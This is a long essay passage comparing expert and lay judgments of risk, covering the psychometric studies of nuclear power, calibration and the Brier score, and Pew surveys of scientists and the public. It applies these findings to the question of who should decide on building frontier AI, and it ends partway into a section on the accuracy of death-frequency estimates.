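# Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk, and Who Should Decide on Frontier AI

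## What are expert and lay judgments of risk, and how can they be compared?

An expert judgment of risk is an estimate of danger by someone with recognised training or professional experience in the field the danger comes from, and a lay judgment is an estimate by anyone else. The two often differ, and since the 1970s psychologists, engineers and philosophers have tried to find out by how much, why, and which side is more often right. Many of the cases they studied were technologies such as nuclear power and industrial chemicals.

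Artificial intelligence is a newer case and in some ways a harder one. A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are trying to build systems that surpass people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many of the two companies' staff no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that the White House's terms for the industry amount, in part, to an instruction to police itself. Nearly everyone else who would live with the outcome has no say in the decision. Should that change, and if so, whose judgment should count for what?

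Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. By Mills's account, the companies' internal models were not yet superhuman in late November 2026, although an Anthropic mathematician had already used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

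Recent American documents use a confusingly similar term, "Super Intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with this term in federal usage. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term covers everything that US law already classed as AI. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set.

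### Two meanings of risk

In ordinary speech a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen but need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets five technical senses beside this loose one: "risk" can mean the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, its expected size, or the condition of someone who decides with known probabilities. Expected size has become the standard sense in many disciplines since 1975, when a large American study of reactor safety adopted it. It is a product:

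risk = probability × harm

When several outcomes are possible, the risk is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm, which is commonly measured in deaths. A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people therefore carries a risk of 10 deaths a year, the same as a road on which exactly 10 people die every year. The US National Research Council (1989), in *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, uses "hazard" for the harm that could happen and "risk" for that harm together with its probability. If a severe hurricane strikes one coast every 20 years and a similar coast every 200, both face the same hazard, but the second faces a tenth of the risk.

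Few people would regard the plant and the road as equally bad, and this need not be an arithmetic mistake. In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Slovic (1997) reviewed studies in which experts tended to equate risk with expected deaths, while the public also considered factors such as dread, lack of control, unfairness in who bears the danger, and harm to future generations. Many disagreements about risk may therefore arise because experts and the public define it differently.

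The expert definition of risk also depends on values. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee, because machines let fewer miners dig the same amount. A government that needs the coal will look at the first figure, and a union leader will look at the second. Slovic concluded from examples like this that danger is real, but "real risk" does not exist apart from the people who define it, so whoever sets the definition has power over the decision. His conclusion seems right about the choice of measure, but less so about the estimates people make after choosing one. If two people agree to estimate how many miners per thousand will die next year, the accident register will show whose estimate was closer.

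A fair comparison of expert and lay judgments has to ask both groups a question they will interpret the same way, and an influential study that Slovic and others published in 1985 did not quite do this. They asked 15 experts and three groups of laypeople to rank 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, objected that the wording let people consider other factors, such as whether the risk is voluntary. The experts seem to have interpreted the question as asking only about the number of deaths, but the laypeople may not have. Someone who ranked nuclear power above motor vehicles could still have known that motor vehicles kill more people each year.

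Wording sways experts too. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. The share who chose radiation was 18% when the researchers gave the odds as chances of survival and 44% when they gave the same odds as chances of death. The difference was as large among physicians as among everyone else.

### Who counts as an expert

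People are considered experts because of their training and experience, but neither guarantees accuracy. Wright and colleagues warn that expert status may have little to do with skill at a particular judgment. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one experiment they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than laypeople did, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention to the results. Trainee life-insurance underwriters earn good marks by matching their seniors' judgments, and it may take 20 years for an applicant's death to reveal a mistake.

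A layperson is someone without training or experience in the field concerned, whatever else they know, so everyone is a layperson about most things. The experts in the 1985 study rated hazards including mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, and Wright and colleagues doubt that they could have had substantial knowledge of them all.

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually without special training in the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave this name to the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments they ran from 2011 with money from the US intelligence services. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so the record is much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

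With AI, the first difficulty is deciding which fields' members count as experts. Engineers who train frontier models know how the systems behave in tests that outsiders never see, but they may know little about epidemics or power grids, and they are paid by companies that want to keep building the models. University researchers have less of a stake in continued development but often lack access to the strongest models. Safety researchers study how AI systems act against their makers' intentions, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to choose that work, so the group's average opinion partly reflects who joined it. Economists know how earlier technologies changed employment and growth, and professional forecasters know how often confident predictions fail.

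The press calls all of these people "AI experts". Yet a statement such as "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040" combines claims about what AI systems will be able to do, whether their makers will keep control of them, how firms and states will use them, and how well societies will respond. Nobody has professional experience in all of these areas, so the result of a survey of AI experts depends heavily on which of these groups the surveyors invited.

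### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they put the chance of rain at 70%. American weather forecasters come very close to this, which the National Research Council attributes to the conditions of their work. They make many forecasts of the same kind, start from long statistical records and computer predictions, and learn quickly and unambiguously whether it rained. Most professional risk assessors have few of these advantages, so they are predictably overconfident.

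Ranking hazards correctly is different from estimating their levels correctly. A person who believes that every cause of death kills ten times as many people as it does will rank all the causes correctly and get every number wrong. Wright and other colleagues found a milder version of this in 2002, when they asked life underwriters and students to judge how likely various causes of death were. Both groups ranked the causes fairly well but overestimated almost all of the likelihoods, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. A good ranking may be enough for a government deciding which danger to tackle first. Deciding whether to accept a danger at all also requires a good estimate of its level, and the dispute over superhuman AI is about the level of risk.

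The most common single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is now usually calculated as the mean of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, 70% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday, the score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18.

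| Day | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Wednesday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The mean is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Nearly all of the penalty comes from Tuesday, because squaring makes one large error count far more than several small ones. The formula also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% should expect a worse score from stating any other number.

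Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and still have different Brier scores. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Over time, that forecaster's score averages 0.21. Another forecaster who says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the others, and whose numbers also match the frequencies, gets a better score of about 0.11.

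### Rare disasters and the limits of scoring

Testing such estimates requires many outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and ten years pass without one. The probability of this was about 99% (0.999¹⁰) on the first estimate and about 99.9% (0.9999¹⁰) on the second, so the decade favours the second expert by a ratio of only 1.009 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now put 50.2% on the second. It would take about 2,560 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the second expert by ten to one.

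The Brier score also barely distinguishes an accurate forecast of a rare disaster from one that rules it out. If the true yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, an expert who gives that figure can expect a score of 0.000999, and one who calls the disaster impossible can expect 0.001.

Years without a disaster are evidence against high estimates of risk. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10, a decade without one would have a probability of only 35%. Experience can therefore discredit an alarmist fairly soon, but a complacent expert will look right until a disaster happens. According to the National Research Council, the absence of a disaster so far may mean that there is no danger, that the probability is very low, or that luck has been good. A risk can be large even when its probability is low, if enough people could die. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing eight billion people amounts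 to 800,000 expected deaths a year.

When many similar objects exist, analysts can pool their records. About 1 dam in 300 fails when first filled with water, so the record of a few thousand dams is enough to check an engineer's estimate (though civil engineers, according to the Council, do not normally make one). Without such records, analysts may draw up a fault tree. They list the smaller failures that together would produce the disaster, estimate the probability of each from experience, and combine them. The result can be wrong if the list omits a cause of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 times. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail together, but if they are in the same factory hall, a single fire can destroy them all. Analysts are also prone to leave out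 human error and deliberate interference.

There is no pool of past cases for superhuman AI, and the years so far without disaster involved weaker systems. The risk may also change with what people do about it. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a forecast of disaster may prompt the precautions that prevent it, and nobody will see what would have happened without them. Wright and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a prediction helps make itself come true. A waiter guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them poor service, and takes the poor tips as proof of good judgment.

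Forecasters can still be scored on nearer-term questions, such as when an AI system will pass a given test. Those scores cannot establish how far skill at such questions carries over to estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which remains a matter of judgment.

### Danger, acceptance and authority

People who argue about whether companies should build superhuman AI tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is who estimates the danger better, which is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle. The second is how much danger is acceptable given the benefits, which is a question of value. Opinion polls bear more directly on this question than on the first. The third is who has the right to accept the danger on behalf of others, which is a question of authority that answering the first two does not resolve.

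Judging a risk involves values as well as facts. Chlorine in drinking water, for example, protects people from typhoid but also reacts in the water to form compounds that can cause cancer. Experts agree that these cancers kill fewer people than typhoid once did. The National Research Council asks whether that is enough to decide the matter, since typhoid is a short illness that doctors can usually treat, and cancer is a long one that they often cannot. How much proof to demand also depends on values. Scientists generally worry more about announcing an effect that does not exist than about missing one that does. An airline that suspects an engine defect should have the opposite priority and delay the flight, even though the engine may turn out to be sound.

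Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, divides the ethics of risk in a similar way, asking who should define risk, who should evaluate it, and under what conditions anyone may impose it on a society. She notes that risks to a whole society are mostly involuntary, unlike the risks of a fatty diet. Superhuman AI would be an extreme case, since even people who declined to use it would share the danger.

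Amodei's reasons against halting development show how easily estimates and value judgments mix. He believes that AI can be built safely, that the benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. The first belief is an estimate, and someone who builds these systems deserves a hearing on it. The other two also involve estimates, but using them to justify going ahead means weighing cures and security against some chance of catastrophe, and experience of training models gives nobody special standing to make that judgment for others. Amodei (2026) grants part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that society must have a say in how the technology is used. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but still objected to leaving so much power with him. Better forecasts would not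 end that disagreement, because it is about who decides.

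## How far do experts and the public disagree about technologies, and why?

Experts and the public disagree greatly about some technologies and only slightly about others, and sometimes the experts are more worried. The best-known evidence comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for statistical patterns in the ratings. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, three psychologists in Oregon, did much to develop it in the late 1970s. They wanted to know what people mean when they call something risky, and whether experts mean the same thing.

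### Thirty hazards and four groups

Their central study, *Rating the Risks*, appeared in 1979. (The 1985 paper whose wording Wright and colleagues criticised reports the same ratings.) The 110 participants in the 1979 study were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, 25 members of the Active Club (a service club for business and professional people) and 15 experts from around the United States whose work involved assessing risk. The experts included a geographer, a lawyer, an economist and a biochemist.

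Each participant ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk and gave the least risky a score of 10. The other scores had to be in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times the risk. The table shows how ten of the 30 ranked by each group's average scores, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Activity or technology | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
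| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

The experts ranked nuclear power far lower for risk than the League and the students did, but they ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming higher than any lay group did. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The students and the Active Club ranked pesticides eleven places apart, with the experts in between.

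The researchers then found estimates of how many Americans died each year from 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with these deaths, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Squaring the correlations shows that annual deaths statistically account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' scores, and between 25% and 38% of the variation in the lay groups' scores. The researchers concluded that the experts had treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths.

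The experts' figure probably overstates their accuracy a little. Deaths from handguns or plane crashes can be counted, but the death estimates for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants came from uncertain models of poorly understood processes. Risk analysts built those models, so on these items an expert could match the "true" figure by agreeing with other analysts.

Mistaken estimates of annual deaths don't seem to explain why laypeople rated nuclear power so risky. League members and students rated it the riskiest of 30 hazards, yet estimated that it would kill the fewest people in an average year. Their risk ratings reflected what they thought could happen in a bad year. The researchers asked how many times more people would die if the next year were disastrous. From the answers, they calculated that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in such a year, and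 more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

The American reactor safety study of 1975 estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. With 100 reactors running, the chance of such an accident in any one year was about 1 in 2,000,000. The disagreement over nuclear power was therefore mostly about a rare disaster. Fear of disaster explains much less of the disagreement about the other hazards, since few of them could kill thousands of people at once.

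### Dread and the unknown

All four groups also rated the 30 hazards on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread. The groups' average ratings were very similar. Experts and laypeople agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, but disagreed over whether this made it riskier. The researchers could predict the average risk scores of the League and the students almost perfectly from dread, deadliness and the estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

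Many of the qualities were correlated. For example, people tended to think they understood and could control the risks they took voluntarily. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for summarizing correlated ratings with a few underlying scales, reduced the qualities to two factors. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described the same two factors in ratings of 81 hazards on a longer list of qualities. Dread risk is the degree to which people feel a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and fatal, with dangers and benefits falling on different people. Unknown risk is the degree to which it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Reactor accidents score high on both factors, handguns score high on dread risk but low on unknown risk, and bicycles score low on both.

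Dread mattered more than the other factor. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also used the two factors to explain why small accidents can have large consequences. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that engineers did not have a new and dreaded technology under control. A train crash can kill dozens without having that effect, because people already know the risks of trains.

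These near-perfect predictions are for group averages. Averaging the scores of 40 people cancels out most of their personal differences, so a formula can fit the average closely but individuals badly. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg estimated that the usual psychometric factors explain only about a fifth of the variation between individual ratings. Dread explains a good deal about why Americans on average feared reactors more than bicycles, but much less about why some feared reactors more than others did.

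### When scientists are the more worried side

Early studies focused mostly on nuclear power, which gave the impression that the public always fears technology more than experts do. Later surveys covered more subjects. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* compares the views of 2,002 American adults, interviewed in August 2014, with those of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), who answered online that autumn. The two groups differed on all 13 issues that Pew could compare, and by at least ten percentage points on 11 of them. The table shows eight of the issues that involve some danger.

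| Statement | AAAS members who agree | Public who agree | Gap (points) | More worried side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 | Public |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68% | 28% | 40 | Public |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 37 | Scientists |
| World population growth will be a major problem | 82% | 59% | 23 | Scientists |
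| The US should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 | Public |
| The US should allow more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% | 20 | Scientists |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | 18 | Unclear |
| The US should use more fracking | 31% | 39% | 8 | Scientists |

Scientists were more worried than the public on four of the eight questions. The vaccine row is unclear because a parent can consider a vaccine safe and still object to compulsion. The nuclear, drilling and fracking questions also ask about policy, so the answers mix estimates of danger with views on energy, landscape and cost. Only the first three rows are plainly about facts, and they contain the three largest gaps. Lee Rainie, who directed the research at Pew, found no general rule behind the 13 results. He said that one had to go issue by issue, according to PBS's *Study reveals wide gaps in opinion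 between scientists and general public* (2015).

Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015) compared the whole AAAS membership with narrower groups, because anyone may join the AAAS and a biologist has no special knowledge of reactors. The narrower groups' answers often differed little from those of the whole membership. 87% of all members and 93% of working Earth scientists with doctorates attributed climate change mostly to human activity. Among working biomedical scientists with doctorates, 92% called GM food safe.

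On energy, however, support depended heavily on the experts' field. Support for more nuclear plants was 79% among physicists and 66% among Earth scientists. Support for fracking (fracturing underground rock to release oil and gas) was 53% among engineers, 42% among Earth scientists and 25% among biomedical scientists, compared with 39% among the public. Engineers therefore look less worried about fracking than the public, while biomedical scientists look more worried. Both groups have relevant knowledge, engineers about wells and biomedical scientists about how polluted water affects people.

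Experts and the public worried about different risks of nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 1,015 American adults with 363 nanotechnology researchers, using identically worded questions. The researchers came from a list of about 1,000 US scientists whose recent work in the field had been cited at least five times, a far better expert sample than the 15 experts of 1979.

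The public worried more than scientists about five of seven possible harms from nanotechnology: lost privacy, lost jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. Scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems, though by modest margins. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health, and 20% and 15% about pollution. Scheufele, who led the survey, said there that the scientists were worried because the research on these effects had not yet been done. Specialists had been discussing the shortage of toxicity studies for some time, but newspapers, whose coverage was mostly favourable, had paid little attention.

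By contrast, a smaller Swiss study, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), found the public more concerned than the experts. Its 46 experts were chosen because they were easy to reach, so the American survey deserves more weight, at least for the United States.

Laypeople also tend to consider some risks smaller than experts do. Hammitt's *Risk Perception*, a set of slides for a European Commission meeting, lists hurricanes, avian flu and dietary supplements as examples.

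### Are these differences really about expertise?

The strongest criticism of this research came from Rowe and Wright (2001). In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, they examined all nine empirical studies that had compared expert and lay judgments of risk. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or that experts' assessments are closer to the truth.

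One of their two main complaints was that the early studies had weak methods, especially small and mixed groups of experts. The 15 experts in the 1979 study, for instance, assessed risks for a living but could hardly have known all 30 hazards well. Such a study compares people who think about risk in general with people who do not. It doesn't show how a nuclear engineer would judge the risks of reactors, or a surgeon the risks of surgery.

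The later studies often used real specialists but did not separate expertise from age, sex and education. Specialists in technical fields were mostly men, and they were older and better educated than the average citizen. These traits are also related to how people perceive risk. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) cite an analysis of four hazards, including plane crashes and house fires, in which women, Black people, younger people and the less educated all felt more dread. If men rate chemicals as less dangerous than women do, whatever their jobs, a survey that compares mostly male chemists with a cross-section of the public will find a gap even if training in chemistry has no effect.

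Rowe and Wright showed that the evidence was poor, so a difference may still exist. The later Pew and nanotechnology surveys address part of their criticism, because they included hundreds or thousands of scientists, and Pew could check the views of specialists separately. Neither comparison adjusted for age, sex and education, but the gap on GM food is too large for these traits to explain easily. Among the adults surveyed, 47% of men and 28% of women called GM food safe. Among those with postgraduate degrees, 57% did, which was still 31 points below the scientists. However, a fair part of the 20-point gap on nuclear power could come from the sort of people who become scientists.

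A full adjustment could also remove too much of the gap between experts and the public. Education is part of what makes someone an expert, so comparing toxicologists with equally educated historians measures only what toxicology adds. That comparison is right for a psychologist studying how expertise affects thinking, but a government facing worried citizens and confident scientists has to deal with the whole gap, whatever its causes.

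*The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2002), a later study of Swedish nuclear waste specialists, also supports Rowe and Wright on how experts reach their judgments. The specialists rated nuclear risks much lower than the public did, which suggests that experts and the public really do differ on the size of risks in the experts' own field. But the specialists' ratings varied with qualities such as dread in much the same way as the public's. The familiar claim that experts judge risk by expected deaths while the public judges it by dread depends heavily on one study of 15 experts, and it did not hold for these specialists, who had more relevant knowledge.

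### Five explanations for the public's view

The psychometric researchers themselves favoured the explanation that laypeople mean more by "risk" than experts do. It fits the nuclear ratings, where the same people gave the lowest death toll and the highest risk. If dread and catastrophe count for so much, though, people should be willing to pay a good deal more to avoid a dreaded death than an ordinary one. Hammitt collected studies that tested this, and the extra payments were small:

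- In Taiwan, people would pay twice as much to avoid lung disease from polluted air as to avoid liver disease from drinking water.
- In Britain, they would pay 50% more to prevent deaths in the Underground than on the road, but less than 25% more for deaths in train accidents or fires.
- In the United States, they would pay nothing extra to avoid fatal lymphoma instead of a fatal car crash.
- In Japan, they would pay nothing extra to prevent a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.005 and 20,000 deaths instead of a routine loss of 100 lives a year. The expected toll is the same, since 0.005 × 20,000 = 100.

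A factor of two is far too small to move the hazard with the fewest expected deaths to the top of a list of 30. Perhaps people care about things these studies left out, such as ruined land or whether somebody else made the decision. Or perhaps they give dread less weight when they have to pay for it.

Hammitt also reports an objection by the political scientist Howard Margolis, who suspected in 1996 that this explanation reverses cause and effect. He thought people first come to disagree with the experts, and then call the technology dreadful and uncontrollable because those words are on the questionnaire. I have found no test that settles this, but one result in *Rating the Risks* counts against it. The experts described nuclear power in nearly the same terms as the laypeople did, although they had no fear of it to justify.

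The affect heuristic is the use of good or bad feelings about something as a shortcut to judging its risks and benefits. Risky technologies are often useful, since few people would tolerate a danger that brought them nothing, yet people tend to judge the technologies they consider highly beneficial to be safe. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) found that this inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits but gave them no information about its risk, and many then lowered their estimates of the risk.

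Feelings may also explain why people treat two sources of radiation so differently. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, noted that people often underestimate the risks of diagnostic X-rays but dread nuclear power, and suggested that this is because they associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons. The affect heuristic has good experimental support as an account of how people judge. But it can explain a gap between experts and laypeople only if the two groups feel differently about a technology, and that difference would then need its own explanation.

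Margolis argued that the disagreement depends on what people notice. People who notice only the danger favour caution, those who notice only the benefit see no reason to give it up, and those who notice both weigh one against the other. This would explain why the public worries more than experts about some technologies and less about others. People who live near a reactor think about accidents and seldom about where their electricity comes from, while people who take dietary supplements think about their health and seldom about side effects.

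Mistrust may also help explain the disagreement, and people have some grounds for it. Slovic and his colleagues recalled that doctors once irradiated enlarged tonsils and that officials let people watch atomic bomb tests from close by. On GM crops, Pew Research Center found that 67% of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects. This is doubt about scientists' knowledge rather than their honesty, so reassurance from an honest scientist would not remove it.

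Trust seems to matter most where people know least. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities saw smaller risks and larger benefits in hazards they knew little about, but not in familiar ones. Here too, it is unclear whether trust shapes people's views of a technology or results from them. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded from British data on GM food that trust in regulators was largely a consequence of people's general attitude to the technology. Trust also does not easily explain the disagreement over nanotechnology. Scheufele and colleagues found that university and industry scientists were among the sources the public trusted most on nanotechnology, yet the public still worried more than the scientists did about five of the seven harms.

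People's worldviews, meaning their general ideas about how society should work, clearly divide the public on some risks. Pew Research Center (2015) reported strong political differences over climate and energy, along with differences between age groups that remained after controlling for politics and education. Worldview explains less well why scientists differ from the public. In an earlier Pew survey, in 2009, 55% of AAAS members called themselves Democrats and only 6% Republicans. This political leaning fits their opposition to oil drilling and their concern about the climate. But the scientists favor nuclear power more than the public as a whole does, even though Democrats among the public favor it less than Republicans do.

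The remaining explanation is the "deficit model", which holds that people fear technologies because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them the science would change their minds. It is partly right. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed American toxicologists and laypeople, and found that the laypeople were much less likely to consider the dose. Many thought that a chemical was either dangerous or safe, and that any contact with a dangerous one was harmful. Someone who believes this will worry about traces of pesticide on an apple. Education or scientific knowledge also strongly predicted Americans' views on GM food, nuclear power and animal research, according to IEET's *Politics Don't Always Play a Role in Attitudes Toward Science Issues*, which discusses Pew's data.

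News coverage may add to the problem. Slovic and his colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles on accidents as on diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People also tended to think that the causes of death covered most were the most common, with a correlation of about 0.70. The psychologists caution that editors may print what already worries their readers.

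As a general theory, though, the deficit model fails. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable to it. On some subjects, people who know more are more divided. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan and colleagues, 2012) tested about 1,500 Americans and found that greater scientific literacy went with slightly more worry about the climate among those who valued equality and community, but less worry among those who valued authority and free enterprise. With nanotechnology, the public was calmer than the scientists because it didn't know that toxicity research was missing, so more information would have alarmed people.

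None of these explanations accounts for every gap between experts and the public. Ignorance of dose probably explains a good part of the dispute over pesticides and perhaps GM food, and the potential for disaster probably explains much of the dispute over nuclear power. The disputes over drilling and fracking have more to do with politics. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Dan Kahan are among those who disagree about what governments should do about fears with such different origins.

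### What sways the experts

Psychologists studying risk perception first asked what was wrong with how the public judged risk. They studied experts the same way only later, and found many of the same influences on their judgments.

Experts' judgments of risk vary with who employs them. Kraus and her colleagues found that toxicologists who worked in industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. All of them had scientific training, so the deficit model, which attributes disagreement to a lack of scientific knowledge, does not explain the difference. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal experiments can predict what a chemical will do to people, which is one of the main assumptions behind their profession's risk estimates. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether industry changes people's opinions or hires those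 who already hold them. In both cases, a panel made up mostly of industry toxicologists would probably report lower risks than a panel of academics, even if everyone answered honestly.

Toxicologists' feelings about a substance also influence how risky they think it is. Slovic and several colleagues asked members of the British Toxicological Society to quickly rate how good or bad they felt 30 substances were, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke. They then asked how risky a tiny exposure would be, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Every answer should have been close to zero, but the toxicologists saw more risk in the substances they disliked.

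Male and female scientists judge risks differently, much as men and women in the general public do. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans and found that white men rated a long list of hazards as less dangerous than everyone else did. Most of this difference came from roughly 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. They were better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and trusted experts and institutions more. Biology is an unlikely cause, since it would have affected the other white men too. Social position and worldview seem more plausible.

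Scientific training does not remove the difference between men's and women's perceptions of risk. In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found that women in the physical sciences saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did. The average opinion in a mostly male profession partly reflects that imbalance, and readers of a report by "the experts" cannot tell how much.

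Experience can also narrow the range of problems an expert considers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein drew a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start, and removed several branches from some copies. Students who saw a shortened tree should have assigned the missing problems to the branch called "all other problems". In one version, that branch's share should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. An incomplete diagram can therefore keep engineers from considering a possible disaster, while vivid stories can make the public think about one too much. For this reason, the psychologists declined to infer from the nuclear dispute alone which side had the better estimate.

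How certain experts are may depend on how close they are to the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved in American missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), and summarised what he heard in a curve he called the certainty trough, which plots uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is produced. The people who build and test a system are fairly uncertain, because they know how much judgment goes into a published accuracy figure. Uncertainty is lowest among programme managers and other loyal users, one step away, who see the finished figure and trust it. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology.

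MacKenzie sketched the curve without measuring it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later compared it with her years of fieldwork among American climate scientists and found that it fitted them only partly. Climate modelers knew their models' weaknesses in detail, but they had also put years of work into the models and at times spoke as if the simulations were the real atmosphere. Some of the sharpest doubts came from meteorologists who worked with observations and could compare the models' output with the weather.

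## Who is more accurate when the outcome can be checked?

Employers, feelings and habits of thought can all sway a judgment without making it wrong. Checking who is right means comparing estimates with what happened, and few researchers have done this for both experts and laypeople. Of the nine studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed in 2001, only the one with 15 experts and 30 hazards had measured accuracy. In later, better tests, the experts' advantage ranged from large to none.

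### What laypeople know about causes of death

Judgments about how often people die from different causes can be checked against government death counts. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. This wording left little room for participants' dread or views on fairness to affect their answers.

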